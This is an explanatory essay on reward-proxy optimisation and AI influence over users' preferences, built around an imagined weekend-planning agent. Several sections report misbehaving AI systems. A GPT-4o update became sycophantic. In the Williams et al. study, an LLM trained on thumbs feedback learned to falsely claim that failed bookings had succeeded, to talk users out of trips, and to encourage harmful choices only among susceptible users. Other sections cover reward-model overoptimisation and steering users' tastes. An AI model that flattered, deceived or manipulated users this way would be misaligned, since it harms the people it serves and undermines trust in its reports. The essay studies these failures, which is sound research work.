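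Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be as large as one likes. Roughly, any sufficiently extreme change to the world must be either impossible or bad for the person, and the missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. Mara's bank balance is a better example than her free time, because an agent that can borrow in her name could push the balance far below zero to pay for better boats. When both conditions hold, the result doesn't depend on the robot's optimisation method.

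The paper also works through the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility ended up lower than it started, whichever two attributes the designers put in the proxy.

The theorem assumes that the robot eventually pushes its proxy as high as it can go. Real systems usually stop well before that. Designers have to find the right stopping point by measurement, because the theorem does not give it.

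### How far is too far

Over-optimisation means pushing a proxy so far that the thing it stands for gets worse. Measuring this with people would be expensive, because researchers would have to keep asking them to judge new answers as the optimisation went on. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large reward model. They treated its "gold" scores as the truth and used it to produce 100,000 comparisons for training smaller reward models. They then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models and tracked how the gold score changed.

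The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself. They used the KL divergence to measure how far each method had moved the answers. It is zero when two versions of a system give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand.

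The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept going up. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

gold score with best-of-n = d(α − βd)

gold score with reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)

The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score in the best-of-n formula peaks when d is 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. It is back to zero when d is 4, or about 24 million answers, so searching through all of them would do no better than taking the first. Gao and colleagues based the formula on searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it held up when they checked it on searches of up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem.

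Random errors explain why a day with a high score tends to be less good than its score predicts. Suppose the reward model's errors about Saturdays vary as much as the Saturdays do, and both follow a normal distribution. A Saturday that scores 4 points above average will then be, on average, only 2 points better than a typical one, because its high score comes partly from its merits and partly from a lucky error. But the highest-scoring day is still the best choice available, so errors of this kind can't make the gold score fall.

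Gao and colleagues think it falls mainly because the search reaches answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Similarly, if Mara always preferred the longer of two days lasting four to nine hours, an agent that learned this from her could plan her an 18-hour day.

Some later methods skip the separate reward model and train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges the quality of the answers. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse, which suggests that designers can't solve the problem by correcting a single bias.

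Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a given amount of data can take a system. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of K and log M)

where K is the KL divergence the designer allows and M is the number of comparisons. Once K passes log M, optimising harder gains nothing and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More data raises the limit very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 takes √log M from 2.5 to 3.6. For best-of-n, the theory implies that twice as many comparisons justify searching through roughly twice as many answers.

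They tested this with a newer gold model and reward models of three sizes. The highest gold score followed √log M closely, although log M without the square root fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models. The trend also held when they added enough noise to reverse about a third of the preferences.

These experiments treat the gold model's scores as correct by definition, which is a serious limitation when the goal is enjoyment, because Mara may give five stars out of politeness. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that raters' labels can differ from what the raters want, and that the paper's curves don't account for this difference. If Mara's ratings are systematically wrong, a reward model that predicts them perfectly will still reward the agent for the wrong behavior.

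### Thumbs up for flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too flattering and agreeable, a behavior called sycophancy. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who evaluate its answers, so that the answers look preferable without being better.

OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published later the same week, gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up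 and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check.

Giving more weight to thumbs ratings can reward flattery even if nobody decided to reward it. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If thumbs ratings count for a fifth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. Raising their share to two-fifths puts the flattering answer ahead, 7.2 to 6.8.

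The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

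It's unclear how much of this the thumbs signal caused. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed only that signal.

The people who tried the update liked it, so one could also argue that it succeeded if the goal was enjoyment. Someone who chats to ChatGPT for fun may well enjoy being agreed with. But a thumbs-up records a reaction to one answer, and a compliment that pleases Mara on Monday may grate by the tenth time she hears it. OpenAI also reported that the model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. If Mara asks whether to resign after a bad day at work, she wants more than an enjoyable answer.

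### Do people rate agreement more highly?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people each discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat some participants' actions as reasonable and justified, and the other participants' actions as unreasonable and unjustified.

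People who talked to the agreeable version rated its answers 9% higher for quality and their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. They also trusted it more. After the conversation, they were 25% more convinced they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

The comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the other version kept telling people they had behaved badly. Some of the 9% may come from their dislike of that. The experiment does not show how they would have rated an adviser that considered both sides. The researchers also did not ask whether people had enjoyed the conversation. But training uses judgements of quality like these, so a reward model that learned from them could come to give agreement higher scores.

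In the final version, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published under the same title in *Science*, another 801 people read answers to imaginary conflicts. The researchers told some that a person had written the answer and others that an AI had. The supposed source made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Agreement had much the same effect either way, so labelling answers as an AI's work would probably do little to reduce that effect.

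The researchers also tested 11 models without special instructions. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also selected posts from a Reddit forum whose community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the writer was zero by design. The models took the writer's side 51% of the time. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the results don't show whether newer models flatter people more or less.

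### What might help

Adding free time to the score would easily fix Mara's overfull Saturday, if someone thought of it. A new measure helps when it covers something the score had missed, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem still applies if the score omits anything else, such as the money. The GPT-4o update shows that an extra measure can make things worse if it reduces the weight on a better one.

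Designers can avoid this by treating some measures as requirements instead of adding them to the total. In the two-answer example, rejecting any answer that scores below 7 on the main signal would exclude the flattering one, however many thumbs-ups it got. After the rollback, OpenAI similarly committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when trial users liked the model.

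Developers can also account for uncertainty in the score by training several reward models and distrusting options that the models score very differently. Suppose three models give a quiet day by the sea scores of 7, 7 and 6, and a night-time kayak trip 10, 9 and 2. The kayak trip has the higher average, but a cautious agent that goes by the lowest score will choose the day by the sea. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which such methods reduced over-optimisation. These methods can't do much about mistakes that all the models share, though. If all three learned from ratings that Mara gave out of politeness, they may give similar scores that are all wrong.

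The designer can also optimise less, by choosing from 20 possible Saturdays instead of 20,000. A common method in reinforcement learning is to subtract a penalty that grows as the system moves away from where it started. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this had about the same effect as stopping the training early. It didn't raise the gold score reachable at a given distance from the starting point, although they warn that the result may depend on their settings. In either case, someone has to know when to stop, and they can't tell from the reward model's score because it is still rising. The agent could check by asking Mara about some of the days it has planned and keeping her answers out of the training data.

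Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot can safely raise its proxy if it leaves every attribute missing from that proxy unchanged. For example, an agent that was not allowed to change Mara's free hours could still improve her planned ones. This rule is hard to apply because it must also protect things nobody has thought of.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting the person change the goal along the way. When Mara has one planned hour and nine free ones, another planned hour would add 0.41 to her enjoyment and another free one only 0.16. When she has nine planned hours and one free, it's the other way round. If she can tell the agent on Sunday that she was too busy, it can give her more free time the next week. They prove that repeated corrections of this kind can keep improving the outcome, provided the agent doesn't change the world too fast for the person to respond and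 doesn't waste resources. An agent that might waste resources without limit could do harm in any amount of time, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.

Fresh ratings do the same job for a reward model. Instead of training against one model throughout, developers can stop at intervals, collect judgements of what the system now produces and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the training into k equal stages adds

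β × d × log k

to the gold score. Going from one stage to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage, and it must break down when the stages become very short. The new judgements help because they cover the unfamiliar answers that the old model was guessing about. Once the agent had sent Mara on an 18-hour day, she could tell it never to do that again.

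But if people keep pressing thumbs-up for flattery, each new reward model will learn to reward flattery again. The agent would need to ask something different, perhaps whether Mara is still glad a week later that she took its advice about her job. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was changing how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily. Answers to follow-up questions arrive slowly, and fewer people give them, so collecting the thousands of comparisons that a reward model needs would take much longer.

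## When the system changes the person who judges

Asking Mara a week later whether she is glad she took the agent's advice is a useful check only if the agent has not changed how she judges it in the meantime. An agent that plans her Saturdays for a year can get better ratings by planning better Saturdays or by changing how she assesses them. If training reinforces whatever tends to come before a high rating, it will reinforce both, even if nobody intends the second.

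### Ways to raise a rating

The agent could lower her expectations by telling her to expect rain, or by booking two dull weekends before a decent one, which would then feel better than it otherwise would.

The system could also build a habit. If its suggestions arrive at nine every Saturday, Mara may start reaching for her phone at nine without looking forward to anything. She would return more often, but her enjoyment would stay the same.

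Or it could shift her tastes towards whatever is easy to book, so that after ten weekends at the arcade she really preferred it to the sea.

Her report is probably the easiest thing to influence. The agent could raise her star rating without improving her day by asking for it during dessert instead of on the slow bus home, or by mentioning how hard it had been to get the table.

The most direct route is to act on her brain with drugs or electrical stimulation, which is known as wireheading. (In AI research the word can also mean a system tampering with its own reward signal.) In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats with electrodes in certain parts of their brains repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate themselves. Many people took this as a sign of intense pleasure, but Kent Berridge and others have since argued that such stimulation may produce a lot of wanting and not much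 liking. If a better electrode gave Mara real pleasure, her ratings would be both very high and true.

A ban on anything chemical would be too broad, though. A glass of wine with dinner also raises her ratings by acting on her brain, and few people would call that a failure of the agent. She ordered the wine, she knows what it does, and it will have worn off by the time she rates the day on Sunday.

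Her rating is false only if the system manipulates her report. If the system changes her expectations or tastes, she still answers honestly, so checking her answers for honesty would not reveal the change.

### Which tastes should count?

Most training methods assume that a person has one fixed set of preferences, which the system learns and then satisfies. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their model keeps track of a person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges things. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change her state as well as the world. The score of a plan is then

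score = sum over all steps of R_θ(what happens at that step)

where R_θ is the reward function of a person in state θ. The mathematics does not determine which θ to use at each step, so the designer has to choose.

Suppose the agent is planning two Saturdays. On each, it can book a swim, book an afternoon at the arcade, or do nothing and leave Mara at home. A single afternoon at the arcade would change her tastes for good, and the other options would leave them as they are. Her ratings would be:

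| | Swim | Arcade | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tastes | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Tastes after the arcade | 2 | 10 | 5 |

The next table applies four of the eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compare. Under the unanimous rule, a plan passes only if Mara would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of tastes she could end up with.

| Whose tastes count | Two swims | Two arcade afternoons | Two days at home | What the agent does |
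|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: hers at the start | 12 | 6 | 10 | Books the swims |
| Current: hers on each Saturday | 12 | 13 | 10 | Books the arcade |
| Final: hers at the end | 12 | 20 | 10 | Books the arcade |
| Unanimous: all of them | Fails | Fails | Passes | Nothing |

Plans that mix the activities don't change any of these choices.

An agent that goes by her current tastes gives up 3 points on the first Saturday to gain 4 on the second. The gain grows with time, and over ten Saturdays the arcade would score 93 and swimming 60. For a simple class of problems with two sets of tastes, Carroll and colleagues prove that an agent that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the new tastes if they allow a higher average rating. They think going by current tastes comes closest to what recommendation systems do when they maximise engagement over time.

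Judging by her final tastes makes the arcade even more attractive, because the changed Mara, looking back, also gives the first afternoon a 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this method to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge answers after reading them.

Her initial tastes protect her from the arcade. But if she had already come to prefer the arcade when she got the agent, the same rule would make the agent keep her there indefinitely and steer her back whenever she began to miss the sea. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

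The unanimous rule rejects the arcade because the original Mara would give the two afternoons 6 points, compared with 10 for staying at home. It also rejects the swims, because the changed Mara would give them 4. That seems a strange reason to reject the swims, since the changed Mara will exist only if the agent creates her.

The same numbers could describe sailing lessons instead of the arcade. Mara is cold and frightened during the first lesson and rates it 3, but by the second Saturday she wants to do nothing else. The agent that follows her initial tastes never sends her sailing, so she never finds out how much she would want to do it. The unanimous rule again leaves her on the sofa. The two rules that sent her to the arcade now send her to the lessons, which looks like the best result.

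Carroll and colleagues make the same point with two examples. A system could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and an AI trainer could nudge Diana off the couch to exercise. Bob would hate the conspiracy theories at first but later want more of them, and Diana would hate the nudges while she was tired but welcome them once she had energy. The numbers are the same in both examples, so no rule that uses only the numbers can protect Bob and still help Diana.

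The arcade's win by 13 to 12 is only meaningful if a 10 from the changed Mara stands for the same amount of enjoyment as a 10 from the original. One could defend the rule that follows current tastes by saying that it's snobbish to prefer the sea to the arcade, but that wouldn't show that the two Maras' scores are comparable. The original Mara can't solve this by giving the arcade minus a million, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the changed person could exaggerate in reply, and the exaggeration would never end.

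Judging by the person's initial tastes doesn't rule out harmful influence either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An agent that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him writing it after he has come to hate it.

Another idea is to make the agent short-sighted. If it planned only one Saturday at a time, it would book the swim, because it would ignore any later benefit from changing Mara's tastes. But a short-sighted agent would also use clickbait, which gets an immediate reaction but reduces trust later. Carroll and colleagues also consider scoring plans by the tastes Mara would have developed without the agent. This would let her change at her own pace, but the agent would not try to help her do better than she would have without it, and someone would have to guess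 what those tastes would have been.

Their most detailed example is based on *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. A player divides her interest between carrying onions and carrying plates, and each onion she delivers moves her interest in onions halfway to the maximum, from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. A soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes onions has more to enjoy. A robot partner that followed her current tastes could therefore block the plates until she switched to onions and came to like them. If it followed her initial tastes, it might stop her from delivering even one onion, in case she started to like it. Neither robot would be a good teammate. These results come from a worked example, not an experiment, but many people do come to enjoy tasks by doing them.

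### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would learn to influence the people who rate them. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of the test conversations. In each of several rounds, the model talked to simulated users, who responded with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and the researchers then trained it to produce more of what had earned approval.

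The conversations covered personal problems, bookings, politics and decisions about whether to try something harmful. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging harmful choices, leaving out their drawbacks and agreeing with extreme political views. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but the user could not see this. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded and to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A user who believes the lie is satisfied but wrong about what happened. Talking her out of the trip changes what she wants, so the failed booking no longer matters to her.

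At first all the simulated users rewarded this behaviour, which was unrealistic, especially for the conversations about personal problems. The researchers therefore made only some of those users susceptible. When just 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from information about their backgrounds. It encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else sensible advice.

An example with invented numbers shows why training would lead a model to treat such a small group differently. Suppose that most users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 30% of the time, while the susceptible 2% approve of honest advice 30% of the time and of encouragement 90% of the time. Honest advice for everyone gets 79.0% approval. Encouragement for everyone gets only 31.2%, so a model that could not tell the groups apart would stay honest. But a model that can tell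 them apart gets 80.2% by encouraging only the susceptible users. A developer who looked at the average would see a slight improvement.

The researchers tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this had little effect even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings, but in the booking conversations it stopped the lying and left the model steering people away from their trips, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. Models with extra safety training scored better on these tests but did not behave much better towards susceptible users.

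In a version where the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This is weak evidence about the model's aims, because such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But it suggests that asking Mara's agent whether it has her interests at heart would be a poor way to find out.

The study's largest gap is that it had no real users. It shows what behavior training can produce if some people respond in these ways, but not how many people do. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument holds even if only a small minority do, and they cite a separate study with real people in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading their evaluators. Larger models, of up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after the same training. These models are all old and small by current standards,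 and the researchers expect better training methods to make such manipulation more effective.

### A month with a warmer chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that followed people for long enough to see their judgements change. The 2,028 adults in the trial were representative of the UK population by age, gender and race, and talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

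Everyone used the same model, Llama-3.1-70B, but the researchers varied how much it behaved like someone seeking a relationship. They did this with a steering vector, a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with warmth, humour, displays of emotion and talk about itself. Adding the vector made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model more formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned people to five settings, from −1 to +1, and to conversations about either personal matters or UK policy. They also gave half of the people a model that remembered earlier conversations.

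The table compares the two warm settings with the two cool ones. All differences are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Warm minus cool |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling that it understood them | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

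The first figure is an average over the month. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

Habituation to warmth, in which people respond less to warmth as it becomes familiar, explains less than half of the change. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cool versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points, as people came to like them more.

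A developer who relied on first impressions would overestimate how much people wanted warmth. Waiting a month would correct the estimate, but the developer would still choose a warm version because those were still rated higher. The engagement ratings also wouldn't show how people's attachment was changing.

The 6 points of extra sadness, which the researchers call separation distress, are a difference between the groups, not a rise over time. Sadness also rose by about 2 points a week on average, somewhat faster with warmer versions, but most of the rise came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. People also felt less understood by the AI over time, and this decline was faster with the warmer versions.

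Kirk and colleagues also found that for 23% of individual participants, liking fell over the month while sadness at stopping rose, which they treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cool one, one more person showed this pattern. For warm versions combined with personal conversations, the estimate was one more for every 11 people. However, the classification depends on the direction of the two trends, so very small changes could put someone in this group.

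To get evidence that didn't depend on ratings, the researchers offered participants the chance to say goodbye to the AI at the end, which took time and earned them nothing. About 44% did, and the odds were about twice as high as among people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once. But the warm versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cool ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, some perhaps out of politeness.

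Warm versions improved people's mood slightly, by about 2.5 points, but the effect shrank over the month. They had no discernible effect on psychosocial health. The estimated difference in emotional health, a combined measure of wellbeing, anxiety, depression and some aspects of loneliness, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social health it was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out a large average benefit or harm. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

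### How much warmth

Of the five warmth settings, +0.5 scored highest for engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future. The warmest setting, +1, scored lower. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people found the AI's emotional displays and claims about its own life at +1 off-putting, in the way an almost human robot can be.

A developer who adjusted warmth to raise engagement would stop near +0.5 without intending to make people attached, because engagement and attachment peak at about the same warmth. The study tested only five settings, so the true peak could easily lie somewhat to either side of +0.5. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 had a warmth equivalent to +0.28, though newer models may differ.

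The steering vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. In separate tests, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. People may therefore have liked the warm versions partly because those versions agreed with them more.

The trial's design also limits what it can show. The model was open and much smaller than the leading systems of the time, and people chose topics from a menu. They earned £12 an hour, so their daily return is weak evidence that they wanted to come back. Someone who seeks out a companion late at night and talks for two hours might react differently. People were not randomly assigned to a month of use or a single conversation, and no randomly chosen group went without the daily conversations. The trial is therefore much better evidence about warm versus cool AI than about using AI versus not using it.

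An overall rating would have missed nearly all of this. At the end, 93% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study.

### Teachers and friends do it too

Fading excitement alone doesn't mean something is wrong. Kirk and colleagues note that novelty also wears off in human relationships, while healthy attachment deepens and brings benefits. Mara may find her sister's jokes less exciting than she did at twelve and still be sadder when her sister leaves. The researchers were worried because attachment grew while the feeling of being understood declined and wellbeing did not improve.

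Changing someone's tastes is not always wrong either. A teacher who gets a bored class to love poetry changes the students' tastes, as does a friend who drags Mara to her first opera. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that preferences are always changing and that people partly form them by acting. For example, after choosing between two things, people often come to value the one they chose more highly, especially if they had no strong preference before. Even asking about preferences can alter them. The paper also notes that moral education and public health campaigns deliberately shape what people want. If Kanwal and Tran are right, no agent can avoid influencing Mara's tastes.

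Teachers, however, often make their pupils harder to please. If Mara learns enough about music to hear that the band at her local pub is out of tune, she will enjoy going there less, so an agent rewarded for high ratings can do better by keeping her ignorant. It will favour changes that make her easier to satisfy, whether or not they are good for her. A friend who takes her to the opera may also hope she'll like it, but the agent can try thousands of approaches on thousands of people and keep the ones that work.

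One way to tell acceptable influence from manipulation is to look at how the influence works. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says that persuasion can rely on reasons a person is able to evaluate, while manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits weaknesses in her judgement. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about social robots, also considers whose goals the influence serves. It says influence may be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and lets her make an informed refusal.

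The remark about the weather in New York shows why we can't judge a remark by its wording alone. A friend who had just seen the forecast could say the same thing to help Mara. The booking assistant says it to cover up a failed booking, and the remark would stop working if she knew why the assistant said it.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, a 2026 paper, reports that 18% of respondents opposed having an AI try to influence them at all, because they wanted to make their own decisions or worried about bias. The other 82% did not necessarily approve, since some may not have mentioned it.

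One of Kanwal and Tran's conditions is that people endorse changes in their preferences on reflection. This excludes a habit that Mara wishes she could break. It is less useful against a thorough change of taste, because if Mara comes to love the arcade, she will endorse that change as sincerely as she would have endorsed a love of sailing. Asking her beforehand is also of limited use, since she can't yet know what she would come to love.

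But she can agree to a process without knowing how it will turn out. The agent could tell her that she will probably hate the first sailing lesson, that many people who persist get hooked, and that getting hooked would leave her with less time and money for other things. If she then signs up, she has chosen to risk the change. If the agent described the arcade just as openly, including that it is easier to book, and she still said yes, it would be hard to say what the agent had done wrong.

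This works for changes big enough to ask about, but Mara would soon tire of approving every suggestion that might slightly affect her tastes. According to *Responsible Personalisation*, the risk of manipulation is greatest in long-term interactions, where small influences accumulate. The agent could instead keep her old answers and show her every few months what she used to love, what she has stopped doing and which of its suggestions came in between. She might be pleased with how she has changed, or she might want to take something up again and ask the agent to book a swim.

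## Why the result cannot stand in for the activity

Suppose Mara's old answers remind her that she used to love trout fishing, and she asks the agent to arrange a day of it instead of a swim. If the agent scores its plans by how many trout she has by the evening, it will order six from a fishmonger rather than send her to a river, where she might catch one or none. She will miss the day of fishing she asked for, even though she will have more trout than she has ever brought home.

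Adding more details to the score wouldn't solve this. If the score required wild trout in Mara's own cool box, next to a pair of muddy boots, the agent could arrange that too. But Mara wanted to spend the day trying to catch trout, and nothing the agent puts in her kitchen can give her that.

### Goals and purposes

In *Games* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes between the goal of a game, which is what players aim at during play, and the players' purpose, which is their reason for playing at all. When he plays a party game with friends, his goal is to win and his purpose is to have fun. If he plays charades so aggressively that everyone else is miserable, he may win but he fails in his purpose.

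In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen applies the distinction to his own hobby, writing, "Catching fish is the goal—but not the purpose—of fly-fishing" (quoted in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts*, 2026). Looking for fish makes him notice which insects are about at each time of day and how life on the river changes with the seasons. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about the book, he gets bored within a minute if he is left alone at a river, but with a rod he can concentrate for hours. Mara needs the trout because they give her something to try for. An agent that read Nguyen's remark might wrongly decide that she has no real use for them and book her a bench with a view of the water.

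Nguyen calls it striving play when a person temporarily takes on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. In achievement play, she wants the win itself or something that follows from it, such as prize money.

A man and his spouse play racquetball to keep fit. He tries as hard as he can to win, which makes him run about more and keeps the game interesting. But he would turn down free lessons, because if he became much better than his spouse, neither of them would enjoy the game and they would probably stop playing. An agent that saw only how hard he played would conclude that he wanted to win more often, and would book the lessons for him.

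He may care about winning and just think less of a win against a weaker player, but his examples of "stupid games" are harder to explain that way. In Twister, people try to keep their balance, but the funniest part is when they all collapse. In Telephone, they whisper a message round a circle and laugh at what comes out at the end. The result is only funny if everyone was trying to get the message right, so an agent would ruin the game by carrying the message accurately or by asking people to garble it.

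### Choosing the harder way

Nguyen's account builds on Bernard Suits, whose book *The Grasshopper* (1978) defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Suits's longer definition has four parts, and fly-fishing for sport fits them well:

- There is a state of affairs to bring about, which one can describe without mentioning the game. For Mara, it is a trout in her net.
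- Players may use only the means that the rules permit, such as a rod and an artificial fly.
- The rules exclude more efficient means, such as a trawl net or a fishmonger.
- Players accept the rules just because the rules make the activity possible.

Planning software normally looks for efficient means, so it is likely to get the last two wrong. Suits's character Smith has the same difficulty in a passage quoted in Broadview Press' *Philosophizing About Games*. Smith knows nothing about games. He wants to travel from A to C and knows that the best way is through B. When someone tells him he may not go through B, he asks whether there are dragons there.

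The agent doesn't have to make Mara's day as hard as possible. In the Tanner Humanities Center podcast interview *Scoring systems, games, and value capture*, Nguyen describes games as "efficiencies within inefficiency". Basketball players don't bring a stepladder, but they score as efficiently as they can within the rules. The agent can therefore find Mara a good stretch of river, as long as it doesn't net the trout for her. Whether it may tell her exactly where the trout are depends on which rules she has accepted, and she may never have thought about it.

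Some of the things Mara enjoys can't be completed. In *The Midlife Crisis*, Setiya (2014) calls an activity telic if it aims at a final state in which it is complete, and atelic if it doesn't. Walking home is telic, because it is complete once you get there. Going for a walk and hanging out with friends are atelic, because you can stop doing them but never complete them.

Setiya uses the distinction to explain why people who have achieved a lot can feel empty in middle age. They have invested too much in telic activities. Finishing a project removes it from your life, so someone who cares only about finishing things keeps getting rid of what gives her days a purpose. He compares this to making friends for the sake of saying goodbye. An agent that completed all of Mara's projects for her would only remove them from her life sooner.

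Most activities can be described as both telic and atelic, as Setiya agrees in MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*. Catching a trout is telic, but fishing is atelic, and Mara can keep fishing after she has caught one. In Setiya's terms, a striving player takes up a telic goal to enjoy an atelic activity. An agent that ticks tasks off a list will tend to see only the telic goal.

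### When the count takes over

Striving players can drop the goal when the game ends, but *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) is about people who take on a goal and keep it. Value capture happens when someone's values are rich, subtle or still forming, her surroundings present a simpler, often numerical version of them, and that version comes to dominate her decisions without her adapting it to herself.

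Nguyen describes a relative who went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily targets. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

A person can use a number without value capture. She might aim for a daily step count but ask herself every few months whether her body feels any better, and give up the Fitbit if it doesn't. Nguyen also admits that people often want to be captured, and that Fitbits do seem to get them walking. He objects that they end up with values designed to be easy to measure on a large scale, and stop adjusting those values to fit their own lives.

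This is a risk even for an agent that measures enjoyment. Suppose it tells Mara her Saturday's score every Sunday. She might start turning down days that would probably get a 6, including a visit to an old friend who is going through a bad time. She would still say she wanted to enjoy her weekends and be good to her friends, but she would be making decisions by the score. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the metric replaces a person's own way of applying her values, though she still describes them the same way. The agent could keep the score to itself, but then Mara couldn't correct it when it was wrong.

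### Scoring how it happened

A score that depends only on how things stand at the end of the day must be the same for any two days that end the same way. If Mara prefers one of those days to the other, no such score can represent what she wants. The goal has to depend on the whole day, including how the outcome came about and who did what.

A score for the final state is enough if that state includes an accurate record of the day, but it is then a score for the history. If the record is a log that the agent writes, or Mara's memory, the agent may find it easier to produce the record than to bring about the day it describes.

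A simple score for the process might be

process score = sum over all hours of m × 4p(1 − p)

where m is 1 if Mara does the fishing herself and 0 if someone does it for her, and p is her chance of catching a trout in that hour. The expression 4p(1 − p) is 1 when she has an even chance, and falls to 0 when success is either certain or impossible. The table compares four plans, assuming that she can catch at most one trout an hour.

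| Plan | Hours Mara fishes | Chance of a trout each hour | Trout expected | Process score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishmonger | 0 | – | 6 | 0 |
| Overstocked pond | 4 | 0.95 | 3.8 | 0.76 |
| River | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.36 |
| River with no trout | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

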